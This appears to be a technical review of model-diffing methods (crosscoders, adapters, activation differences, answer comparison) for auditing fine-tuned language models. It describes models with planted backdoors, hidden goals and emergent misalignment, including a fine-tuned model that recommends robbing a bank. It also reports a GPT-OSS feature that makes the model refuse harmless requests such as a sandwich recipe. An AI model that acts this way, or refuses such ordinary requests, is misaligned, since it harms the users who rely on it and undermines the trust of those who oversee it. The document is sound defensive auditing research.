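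The new version named an available tool in 19% of its answers, but in 50% on average when the researchers replaced its activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction. All 48 crosscoders raised the score, by between 7 and 64 points. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction removes irrelevant noise. The crosscoders may also be biased towards tool use, because half of their training samples were examples of it. A reconstruction that more than doubles a score is not a faithful copy of the model, so analysts should run behavioural tests on the reconstructed model before they draw conclusions from its features.

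### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a descendant that DeepSeek had trained on transcripts from a larger reasoning model. They did not use a crosscoder. At each layer, they trained a small sparse network, an adapter, to supply the difference between the old and new MLPs:

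output of the new MLP ≈ output of the old MLP + contributions of the active adapter features

Every adapter feature describes a change, so the analyst does not have to separate exclusive features from shared ones. The adapters cover all 28 layers, so the analyst does not have to choose one either. They do not explain changes to the attention modules, which is their main limitation. To check how much this matters, Hu and colleagues built a hybrid with the new version's attention modules and the old version's MLPs. It showed little sign of reasoning, so the MLP changes are necessary for the new behaviour. With the adapters added, the hybrid wrote answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the gain in accuracy.

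A language model sorted 7,000 of the adapter features by the texts that activated them. About 48% looked like general language features, 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6% related directly to reasoning. Hu and colleagues call this a rough measure, and the technical share may partly reflect the reasoning transcripts used to train the adapters. Still, an analyst who looked only for changes that matched the purpose of the update would have ignored about nine-tenths of these features.

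Hu and colleagues examined the model's habit of writing "Wait" and then reconsidering. In one example, the model had correctly worked out that the answer to a problem was 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". The researchers traced which features contributed to this prediction and found some that promote words of hesitation and others active only on formatting tokens in the prompt. They found no meaningful contribution from the number 70 and no features that checked the answer or expressed uncertainty. The trace therefore gives no support for the idea that the model doubted its answer, though a reader of the transcript would probably assume that it did.

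They then identified 5,623 features of these two kinds, or 2.4% of the total, and removed them from the adapters. The table shows the effect.

| | All features | Hesitation features removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Average length of an answer | 7,800 tokens | 3,500 tokens |
| Accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems | 26% | 20% |

Accuracy did not change on the other three benchmarks. Adding only these features to the hybrid raised the rate of "Wait" from almost zero to 8.2, while adding 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. These results are stronger causal evidence than the cheese example because the researchers both removed and added the features and measured the effects over long answers.

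Like the help line's update, the experiment aimed for shorter answers. Performance fell only on AIME25, so a company that tested the shorter version on just the other three benchmarks would have concluded that brevity hadn't hurt performance. Tests of a model trained for brevity should therefore include the hardest cases it will face.

### Differences between training runs

Gemma's chat model, the tool-using model and the reasoning model each came from a single training run. Repeating the training with a different random seed might have changed some of the features. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in Qwen3-1.7B. They used an SAE trained on the base model to find which features at two layers tended to be active together, kept the 10,000 strongest links, and counted how many changed.

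When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of function calls, its distance from the base model corresponded to about 295 to 315 changed links. Two runs that differed only in their seed were about 175 to 195 links apart, so the effect of fine-tuning was clearly larger than the variation between runs. The same was true of Llama 3.1 8B. When they trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the change from the base model was about as large as the difference between reruns. With a light form of reinforcement learning, they could not distinguish the change from the variation between reruns, even though the model had learned its task.

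This limits what one diff can establish about chat fine-tuning in general. With four reruns, the method cannot give a *p*-value below 1 in 5, however large the difference is. But the company needs to assess the particular set of weights it will release. A change that occurred by chance in that training run can harm users just as much as one that every run would produce, so the analyst should not dismiss it as noise. If the company repeats the training, it needs a new diff, even with the same data and settings.

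### New concepts or redirected ones

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning creates new features or mainly puts existing ones to new uses. Chen and colleagues review several studies that support the second view. Jain and colleagues (2024) described fine-tuning on simple procedures as a thin wrapper around abilities the model already had. Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning improved how well a model tracked objects by strengthening the mechanism it already used. Chen and colleagues consider the evidence on reinforcement learning less settled.

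The hesitation features are further evidence for redirection. They depend on very few other adapter features, apart from those on formatting tokens, and otherwise seem to rely on the base model's representations. The base model's 6.8% score on tool choice also supports redirection, though weakly. Shportko and colleagues did not test whether better prompts would have made the base model use tools more, and they do not claim that reinforcement learning created an ability the base model lacked.

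The best evidence for new features comes from Gemma, where no chat-only feature under BatchTopK closely matched a shared or base-only one. If fine-tuning had only redirected an existing feature, one would expect a match. But a new direction may combine several old concepts. For instance, a feature for harmful requests could combine "this is dangerous" with "the user wants instructions", and a base model probably already represents both. There may also be no match because the dictionary is missing the old direction.

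Minder and colleagues admit that a crosscoder cannot show whether a representation is new. If a feature's decoder vector for the base model is zero, this means only that the base model does not use that direction on texts where the feature is active. It may still use the direction on other texts. Adapters have the same limitation. Hu and colleagues say that adapter features show which inputs trigger new computation, but not whether the underlying representation is new.

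Knowing what fine-tuning changed inside a model matters most when it appears to have removed a hazard. Chen and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that training on preferences made a model less toxic by bypassing the directions responsible without removing them. A later update could bring such directions back into use. The engineer should therefore mark the hazard record "controlled" rather than "eliminated" and repeat the toxicity tests after every update.

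## Finding small changes: tests on models with planted behaviours

Chat fine-tuning changes a model so much that an analyst will find something even if the crosscoder misses part of the difference. Most updates are smaller, and the dangerous part of an update can be smaller still. If the help-line model leaves out the ambulance instruction in only some of its answers about chest pain, someone could die, yet the omission affects a tiny share of the tokens in the crosscoder's training text.

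Training rarely gives such a change its own feature, because the feature would hardly reduce the reconstruction error. The table compares three candidate features for the dictionary, using invented numbers for a million tokens.

| Candidate feature | Tokens where it is active | Error removed per token, both versions together | Total error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question (shared) | 50,000 | 2 | 100,000 |
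| Slightly better fit for medical questions (shared) | 50,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| Leaves out the ambulance (new version only) | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Even a feature that only slightly improves the reconstruction of medical questions reduces the total reconstruction error ten times as much as the feature for the hazard. BatchTopK does not remove this bias, because a slight change produces only weak activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* attributes the failure of standard crosscoders on narrow fine-tuning (training on a single topic or task) to this bias.

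### Ten models with a known change

Researchers can count the changes that a method misses if they plant the changes themselves, as in the sleeper-agent test. The ten test models in *Delta-Crosscoder* contain four kinds of planted behaviour:

- False facts (two models): the model trains on about 40,000 synthetic documents that repeat a false claim. One set gives wrong baking advice, such as preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. The other claims that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban, which they in fact rejected.
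- Emergent misalignment (six models): the model trains on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, and then behaves harmfully on unrelated subjects too. Three of these models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B and three of Qwen2.5-7B.
- A taboo word (one model): the model hides the word "gold" and gives hints so that the user can guess it.
- Subliminal learning (one model): the model acquires a liking for cats by training on sequences of numbers that never mention them.

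### How Delta-Crosscoder works

Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two versions. If N is the set of features that the design does not reserve as shared, the term is:

delta loss = ‖(a(new) − a(old)) − Σ fᵢ (dᵢ(new) − dᵢ(old))‖² (for i in N)

Suppose a token's activation vector is (10, 0) in the old version and (10, 0.5) in the new one, and the crosscoder reconstructs both as (10, 0). The squared reconstruction error is 0.25, which is about 0.1% of the vectors' combined squared length, but the crosscoder has missed the entire difference between the versions, (0, 0.5).

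The delta loss has a weight of only 0.005 in the total loss. If it uses the same units as the reconstruction error, missing the change in this example adds 0.25 to the total through the reconstruction error and only 0.00125 through the delta loss. The researchers found that larger weights made the delta loss dominate training and worsened the reconstructions, so the two terms may well use different units.

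Three other measures help to keep small changes in the dictionary.

1. Masking: the design reserves 20% of the features as shared and leaves them out of the delta loss. Otherwise a shared feature could absorb the change through slightly different decoder vectors.
2. Two sparsity budgets: shared features and the remaining 80% each have their own limit on how many can be active. A weak feature for a change therefore does not have to compete with strong shared ones. The listed settings suggest limits of about 400 shared and 200 other features per token.
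3. Paired responses: the old version answers 100,000 general prompts and the new version answers another 100,000. Both versions then read all the resulting texts. If the new version shows its planted behaviour on ordinary prompts, the behaviour will appear in this text without anyone having to know what it is.

The paired responses make up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. *Delta-Crosscoder* does not report what happens when one of these components is removed, so an analyst cannot tell which matter most.

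After training, the researchers ranked the non-shared features by relative decoder norm and examined the three highest. This ranking conflicts with the paper's reversed formula for the norm, which gives high values to the old version's features, so either the ranking or the formula is probably misprinted.

### Coverage and missed changes

The researchers counted a planted behaviour as found if steering with a feature affected the behaviour and the texts that most activated that feature matched it. They compared Delta-Crosscoder with a crosscoder that has designated shared features, and with plain BatchTopK crosscoders that allow 200 or 400 active features per token. The table is based on the successes that the paper names.

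| Planted behaviour | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misalignment in Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False claim about Kansas | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False baking advice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taboo word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
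| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Elsewhere the paper gives BatchTopK with 200 active features a score of four, not five. It also calls the missed models "false positives", with rates of 40% and 60%, though the usual term is false negatives. Delta-Crosscoder does produce some real false positives. In most of the models, only the highest-ranked of the three features had any systematic effect, so an analyst would often examine the other two without finding anything, although three features is a short list to check.

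Finding all ten changes is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, if the ten tests are independent. They do not appear to be, since the other crosscoders succeeded on all three misaligned Qwen models and failed on all three Llama ones. If each of the four kinds of behaviour counts as a single test, the limit rises to 53%.

One of the ten successes is also weak. In the model with the planted preference for cats, steering had inconsistent effects on general prompts. Adding the feature to the old version made it mention animals more, including dogs and dolphins, but it showed no particular preference for cats. The effect was clearer when the researchers asked about a favourite animal. With the feature subtracted, the new version answered that it had none. About 64% of this dictionary's features were dead, compared with 8% with BatchTopK at 200. Counting this model as a miss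 would leave nine successes out of ten, and the highest miss rate compatible with that result would be about 39%.

The researchers knew what they were looking for, which makes a match easier to recognise. In a test closer to real use, they gave a language model each feature's five most activating texts and two steered answers, and asked it to infer what the fine-tuning had been about. It scored well, but the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data by default, so some of the five texts may have come from the data that the language model was supposed to infer.

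A developer who analyses its own update has the fine-tuning data and can use it in the same way, but an outside assessor may not have it. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports a check without this data for two of the models, the one with emergent misalignment and the one with the false claim about Kansas. The crosscoders again learned features that controlled the planted behaviour. However, subtracting the Kansas feature from the new version did not suppress the false claim in this check, although it had in the main experiment. The paper does not report such a check individually for the other eight models, so the score of ten out of ten applies only to an analyst who has the data.

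### The test on identical models

A method built to detect tiny differences might also produce false positives. To test this, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with an identical copy. All the non-shared features had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering and text checks.

For the models trained without fine-tuning data, the paper gives the most extreme value as "52.5", apparently a percentage, and calls it comparable to the main experiment. A relative decoder norm of 0.525 means that one decoder vector is about 11% longer than the other. In the identical copies, the largest difference was about 3%. The difference is therefore larger than the noise, but it is far below the thresholds that Minder and colleagues and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use for exclusive features, so an analyst who applied those thresholds would classify the feature behind a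 planted hazard as shared.

Identical copies are a weak control because they produce identical activations. Any real update changes the activations, even a harmless one, and Chen and colleagues found that even two runs of the same fine-tuning differ. A better control would be a second model fine-tuned on harmless data. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained such a control for each of their backdoored models, using the same prompts but normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls.

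### Hazards that use existing directions

The most important finding for safety work in *Delta-Crosscoder* is that the original model also gave harmful answers when researchers added the feature behind each misaligned model's behaviour, even though it had never trained on the harmful advice. Similarly, the original version of the baking model correctly denied that professionals recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed with the claim when steered.

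The researchers conclude that the direction for emergent misalignment already existed in the old version but was normally inactive. If so, fine-tuning activated an existing direction, and a search for new directions could miss the hazard.

Steering the old version is not enough to prove this. The two versions have very similar later layers, so a vector taken from the new version may have much the same effect in both, even if the old version never produced it. In the false facts example, the original model presumably did not believe that Kansas voters had accepted the ban, since it rejected the claim when asked, yet steering made it agree.

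Better evidence comes from an OpenAI study of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples of wrong advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning in four steps.

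1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's activations for pretraining text.
2. Run the old and new versions on 44 test prompts, and keep the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
3. Steer with each of these features, and keep the ten that most strongly control misalignment.
4. Read the pretraining documents on which the ten features are most active.

The strongest feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The feature's direction must have existed before the harmful fine-tuning, because the SAE was not trained on any of the misaligned models and the feature is active on ordinary documents.

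Researchers have since found the same pattern in other models. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* describes a partial replication on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two models used in Delta-Crosscoder's misalignment tests. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering aligned models with single features. They traced the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency.

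Fine-tuning can also do harm by reducing the activation of a useful feature. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature whose activation fell most in misaligned models represents explanatory, instructional text, similar in tone to ChatGPT. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models. *Delta-Crosscoder* likewise found a refusal feature in models misaligned by training on bad financial advice, although that training was not intended to change refusal. Subtracting the feature made the models comply with harmful requests.

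An analyst should therefore look for changes in how strongly a model uses its existing features, as well as new ones. The company could keep a list of features known to be dangerous or protective and measure their average activation on the same prompts after every update. In the OpenAI study, the rise in the toxic persona feature's activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, even when measured on a single prompt.

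The feature's activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Although the model had not misbehaved in any test at 5%, the rise in activation would be a good reason to inspect the training data and add tests before release.

Such a list covers only hazards that somebody has already connected to a feature. Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy audit because they knew the behaviour in advance, a language model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they ranked the features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts designed to reveal misalignment, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. They did not try the steering step without those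 prompts, so nobody knows whether an analyst who did not already suspect misalignment would have picked out the right features.

### Why the largest change may not be the cause

Ranking features by how much their activation rose has another weakness, which two of the OpenAI researchers later acknowledged. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features that change most need not cause the behaviour. They propose ranking features by attribution instead, which is roughly:

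attribution = (how far the feature is above its average) × (how much a small increase in the feature raises the probability of the answer)

In an invented example, a feature for bullet points rises by 10 but has no influence on whether the advice is harmful, so its attribution is 0. A feature for recklessness rises by only 1 but has an influence of 0.5, so its attribution is 0.5. Ranking by activation would put the bullet-point feature first.

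The researchers ranked features by comparing their attribution on harmful and harmless answers, using 35 pairs from a model trained on wrong health information. The top 100 features in this ranking included more that could steer misalignment than the 100 features whose activation had changed most. The researchers expect the activation ranking to do even worse after broad fine-tuning, which changes many behaviours at once.

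Attribution needs examples of the harmful behaviour, so it cannot find a hazard that nobody has seen. It suits an investigation after an incident. If the help line received a complaint about a missing ambulance instruction, the analyst could collect answers with and without the instruction and find which features caused the difference.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Training a dictionary may be unnecessary when the question is only what an update was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, simply subtract one version's activations from the other's. Their Activation Difference Lens (ADL) takes the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and computes, for each position j:

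δⱼ = average of aⱼ(new) − average of aⱼ(old)

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each text and leaves what fine-tuning added across all of them. The researchers then convert δⱼ into a list of related words and use it to steer the new version. For the model trained to like cats, the words included "cat" and "kitty", and when asked for a joke about a barista, the steered model mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

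An agent based on GPT-5 received this material and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. Other agents could only question the two versions. The table shows the results for 33 models with planted behaviours of the same four kinds.

| Information available to the agent | Broad purpose identified | Specific details identified |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
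| 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

*Delta-Crosscoder* reports that the two methods scored about equally on misalignment and false facts, both were perfect on the taboo word, and ADL did better on subliminal learning. A subtraction therefore identifies the subject of a narrow update about as well as a specially designed crosscoder does. The crosscoder also provides features that an analyst can examine and steer individually.

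These scores probably overstate how well both methods work. The ADL researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to represent a topic all the time because every training example shares it. When they removed the direction from the activations, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but better on ordinary text in two of three models. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even at one part in ten. With equal parts, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, though the models still largely absorbed the false facts. In one small Llama model, the mixing also made the model absorb the false facts less strongly.

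Chat-style fine-tuning left few traces or none. The help line's update falls somewhere in between, since its short answers would share a style but cover many medical subjects. ADL might well show that the update was about brevity, which the company already knows, without showing that the answers no longer mention an ambulance.

The same caveat applies to Delta-Crosscoder, because its ten test models come from the same kinds of narrow training. The Delta-Crosscoder paper calls narrow fine-tuning a hard case, while the ADL results make it look easy. Both can be right, because a crosscoder has to represent everything in both versions and devotes little of its dictionary to a small constant shift. ADL subtracts one version's activations from the other's, which removes what they share and leaves only the shift.

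### Comparing the answers

An analyst can also ignore the activations and compare what the two versions write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers from both versions to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped similar differences and had a language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version gives more dangerous advice". They tested every hypothesis on 500 further prompts with two measures:

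frequency = prompts where the behaviour appears ÷ all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it appears more strongly in the predicted version ÷ prompts where it appears

The alternative, an SAE method, performed about equally well on both measures. Its SAE belongs to a separate model that reads the finished answers, whereas a crosscoder uses the activations of the model versions themselves. The result therefore does not show that comparing answers is as good as using a crosscoder.

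Both methods found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The hypothesis had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). Only the language-model comparison also detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Both methods missed a planted assumption that the user is female, because the model almost never expressed it in its answers to these prompts.

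Kempf and colleagues also ran one of the few diffs of an actual product update, comparing two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They found two undocumented changes in the later preview, which used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%.

The main limit is how often the behaviour appears. If a dangerous omission occurs in one answer in 1,000, the answers to 1,000 prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one example. At one in 10,000, the chance falls to 10%. The company can improve these odds by choosing prompts about emergencies, but then it again relies on somebody having thought of the hazard. Kempf and colleagues say that neither method has been stress-tested enough to serve as a standalone safety audit.

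### Choosing a method and measuring its misses

The methods need different access and answer different questions about an update.

| Method | Access needed | What it gives a change analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Answers from both versions | Visible side effects in plain language, with an estimate of how often they occur |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations of both versions | A quick indication of an unexpected subject in the training data |
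| SAE trained on the old version | Activations of both versions | The rise or fall of existing features, including ones with known hazards |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations and answers of both versions; preferably the fine-tuning data | A short list of changed features for steering experiments |

Comparing the models' answers is a sensible first step because it takes few resources and the findings can be turned directly into new tests. But no combination of these methods has a known miss rate for ordinary updates, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found that every method they tried failed on at least one backdoor or attempt to hide one.

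To measure the miss rate for its own model, the company could make several copies of the training data for the brevity update and plant a different hazard in each, such as leaving out advice to call an ambulance or giving wrong doses for children. The planted examples should be a small part of a varied dataset, since narrow training leaves unrealistically clear traces. An analyst who does not know what the hazards are would then examine the model trained on each copy, along with a few models with no planted hazard.

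At the speed that Minder and colleagues report for Gemma 2 2B, training crosscoders for 20 planted hazards would take about 200 hours on a single A100, not counting fine-tuning the models and collecting their activations. Even if the method found all 20 hazards, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%. The models without a planted hazard would show how many false alarms an ordinary brevity update produces.

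## Comparing versions with different architectures

The help-line company may eventually replace its model instead of fine-tuning it, for instance by switching from a Llama model to a newer Qwen one. The two versions then share no weights and may differ in layer count and activation vector width. Each also has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The Activation Difference Lens fails here because it subtracts one version's activations from the other's. Even if the vectors have the same width, separately trained models have unrelated coordinate systems, so the difference is meaningless. For the same reason, an SAE trained on the old version does not work on the new one.

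A crosscoder can still compare the two models, since it learns separate encoder and decoder vectors for each. Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, at Anthropic, report what they call the first such comparison in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. A safety engineer would still treat the new model as a replacement part and rerun every behavioural test. The diff is therefore unlikely to let the company skip any tests, but it might show which new ones to write.

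### Matching tokens and layers

The crosscoder needs pairs of activation vectors that belong to the same piece of text, but one tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken pair the activations as follows.

1. Skip whitespace and special tokens in both sequences.
2. Compare the text of the next token in each sequence. If it matches, pair the two activation vectors.
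3. If it does not match, extend whichever text is shorter by one token, and repeat until the two stretches of text are the same.
4. Pair the vectors at the last token of each stretch, here "1989" and "9". By that point, both models have processed the whole number.

The procedure aligned 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts for one pair of models and 99.1% for another. Most failures were conversations containing emojis, curly quotation marks or other unusual characters.

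Skipping special tokens is a bigger concern than these failures. Many of Gemma's chat-only features activate mainly on chat template tokens, so a cross-architecture diff that skips these tokens may miss features that control refusal.

The analyst must also choose a layer in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken used middle layers, such as layer 12 of one model and layer 16 of the other. Two such layers may not perform comparable computations, and a concept that one model computes earlier than the other could look exclusive to one of them.

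To check that the crosscoder had matched the models sensibly, the researchers moved steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. They started with a vector v(Llama) for sycophancy, which they had found without a crosscoder, and selected the ten shared features whose Llama decoder vectors were closest to it. They then averaged the Qwen decoder vectors of those features:

v(Qwen) = Σ wᵢ dᵢ(Qwen) / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the cosine similarity between v(Llama) and dᵢ(Llama). Adding the resulting vector to Qwen made it sycophantic, and vectors for evil and for hallucination also transferred. No single feature had a similarity above 0.38 with any of the three vectors, so the transfer relied on combinations of features. The evidence consists of example answers without scores, but it suggests that the shared features correspond across the two models.

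### A dictionary in three parts

An ordinary crosscoder tends to represent concepts as shared by both models. Anthropic compares it to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". An editor using that dictionary to look for words that exist only in French would miss this one.

The bias comes from the way training adjusts the decoder vectors. For a feature i, the slope of the reconstruction error with respect to its old decoder vector is:

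−2 fᵢ × (a(old) − â(old)), averaged over the tokens

Suppose the feature represents a concept that only the new version has, and its old decoder vector is zero. If the old version's remaining error correlates at all with the feature's activation, the slope is not zero and the old vector starts to grow. In the ordinary crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained, the 500 features most biased towards Llama had a median relative decoder norm of 0.88, so fewer than half of them would count as exclusive by the 0.95 threshold that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use.

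The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary before training into old-only features (O), new-only features (N) and shared features (S). An exclusive feature reads and rebuilds the activations of one model only. The loss is:

loss = ‖a(old) − Σ fᵢ dᵢ(old)‖² (for i in O and S) + ‖a(new) − Σ fᵢ dᵢ(new)‖² (for i in N and S) + α × auxiliary loss

The auxiliary loss, with a weight α of 0.03, revives dead features by training them on what the active features don't explain. A new-only feature does not appear in the first term, so the old version's error doesn't affect it. Its old decoder vector stays at exactly zero.

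The split also changes which features get places. In the earlier example from Minder and colleagues, the shared feature got the place because it reduced the error in both versions. In a new-only place, it can reduce only the new version's error, by 0.6. The exclusive feature reduces that error by 1.0, so it gets the place instead.

The analyst decides how many features are exclusive to each model before training starts, so their number does not measure how different the models are. If the new version has fewer exclusive concepts than the features reserved for it, shared concepts can fill the rest, and the same concept may also take a feature reserved for the old version. The relative decoder norm cannot help separate these false differences from true ones, because every exclusive feature has a decoder length of zero on one side by design.

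*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, a second study of models with different architectures, also found that an ordinary crosscoder classes too many features as shared. It compares a small ordinary language model with a small mixture-of-experts model trained separately from scratch. The crosscoder classed many features as shared although each feature's two decoder vectors were almost at right angles. This is weak evidence, because separately trained models could represent the same concept in completely different directions. Even after the researchers designated some features as shared, the rest did not fall into the three clear groups seen in fine-tuned models, and they did not examine what the features meant.

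### The toy test

Nobody knows which concepts two real models share, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial activations. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. The two artificial models shared 1,946 concepts, and each had 51 exclusive ones. To imitate a different architecture, the researchers applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concepts. They counted a concept as recovered if some feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

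They trained the DFC, an ordinary crosscoder and a crosscoder with designated shared features on 800 million pairs of activations, using five random seeds. The DFC recovered the largest share of the exclusive concepts (the highest recall). Its lead was greatest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which the researchers think is closest to real conditions. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with the DFC.

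The DFC also generally produced more false alarms. Some were shared concepts that it assigned to one model, and others were features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, because a missed feature could be dangerous, while further tests can rule out a false one.

Their argument is convincing if the company uses the diff only to look for extra tests. It is less convincing if an assessor expects the company to resolve every reported difference, as is normal for a conventional change, because the company must then document why it closed each false alarm.

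The toy test may also understate the number of false alarms. In the test, every shared concept is a single direction in each model, and one linear formula relates the two models' directions. One real model might use a single feature for a concept that another spreads over several, and the DFC could then report a difference even though the two models behave alike.

### Two comparisons of real models

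Jiralerspong and Bricken applied the DFC to two pairs of open models. One pair was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on Qwen3 8B. Each dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model, and the training text was half web pages and half conversations. The DFC explained 82% of the variance for Llama and Qwen, the same as an ordinary crosscoder.

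| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) | Pro-government statements | Franker answers on topics the model normally avoids |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Claims that the United States is superior | No clear effect |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Refusal to reproduce copyrighted text | Refusals of harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | Attempts to supply the text, mostly invented |
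| DeepSeek's model | Alignment with the CCP | Pro-government statements | Less censored answers |

The researchers steered with each feature on sets of 30 prompts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers. The features had strong effects in their own models and almost none when the researchers tried to reproduce them in the other model of the pair. The answers remained coherent when the researchers steered with the two political features in the first pair. Subtracting the copyright feature made GPT-OSS much less coherent, so this test is better evidence that the feature affects refusal than that it affects only refusal.

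The CCP feature in DeepSeek's model is a weaker replication than it seems, because that model descends from Qwen3 8B and could have inherited the feature. The researchers also expected to find political features, since earlier work had found censorship in a DeepSeek model. The copyright feature is the best support for the claim that a diff can reveal unknown differences, because the researchers did not expect it.

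Anyone who asked both models for song lyrics would have noticed the refusals, though. Kempf and colleagues' method of comparing answers needs no access to a model's internals, so it works with any two architectures. But it can find only differences that appear in answers to the chosen prompts. The DFC found the copyright feature without anyone choosing prompts about copyright, although its training text must have included similar material.

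### The exclusivity score

Since the DFC makes its features exclusive by design, a separate test has to show whether the other model really lacks them. Latent Scaling would require both models to use the same coordinate system. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead train a linear map with a constant shift, independently of the crosscoder, to turn one model's activations into the other's:

a(B) ≈ W a(A) + c

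They then calculate the exclusivity score for a feature of model A in four steps.

1. Use the map to translate the feature's decoder vector into model B's coordinates.
2. Steer model A with the original vector and model B with the translated one, on three open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something", at ten strengths and without steering.
3. Ask Claude to rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
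4. Subtract the rating from 6, so that a score of 5 means the effect did not transfer at all.

The researchers sampled 500 features from each part of the dictionary and kept those with a clear meaning and steering effect. The DFC's exclusive features received a score of 5 more often than the most exclusive features of an ordinary crosscoder, which received a score of 1 more often. All the political features and the copyright feature scored 5.

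A high score can also mean that the map failed. In one published example, a feature made Llama write about floating islands. The translated vector made Qwen repeat "the user is the user" until the text broke down, and Claude rated the two effects as completely different. But Qwen presumably has a concept of islands, and the map may have failed to translate the feature into it.

The formula in the paper may contribute to such failures. It adds the constant c to the translated decoder vector as well. A decoder vector describes a change in activations, and a constant cancels out when one activation is subtracted from another:

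(W (a + d) + c) − (W a + c) = W d

If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, every translated vector contains the same irrelevant offset. They call the score a proxy and acknowledge that it depends on the quality of the map and on Claude's judgement. A useful control would be to translate features that both models are known to share and count how many wrongly score 5.

### Exclusive features without a difference in behaviour

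Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the exclusive features do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In a random sample of features with a perfect exclusivity score, Llama's include descriptions of hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's include leap years and error messages in program code, though both models can surely discuss all of these.

The same is true of many features that look relevant to safety. Llama and Qwen each have "exclusive" features for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safeguards. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that both models refused prompts on these subjects in similar ways, and suggest that each model may implement the same safeguard through a different internal mechanism.

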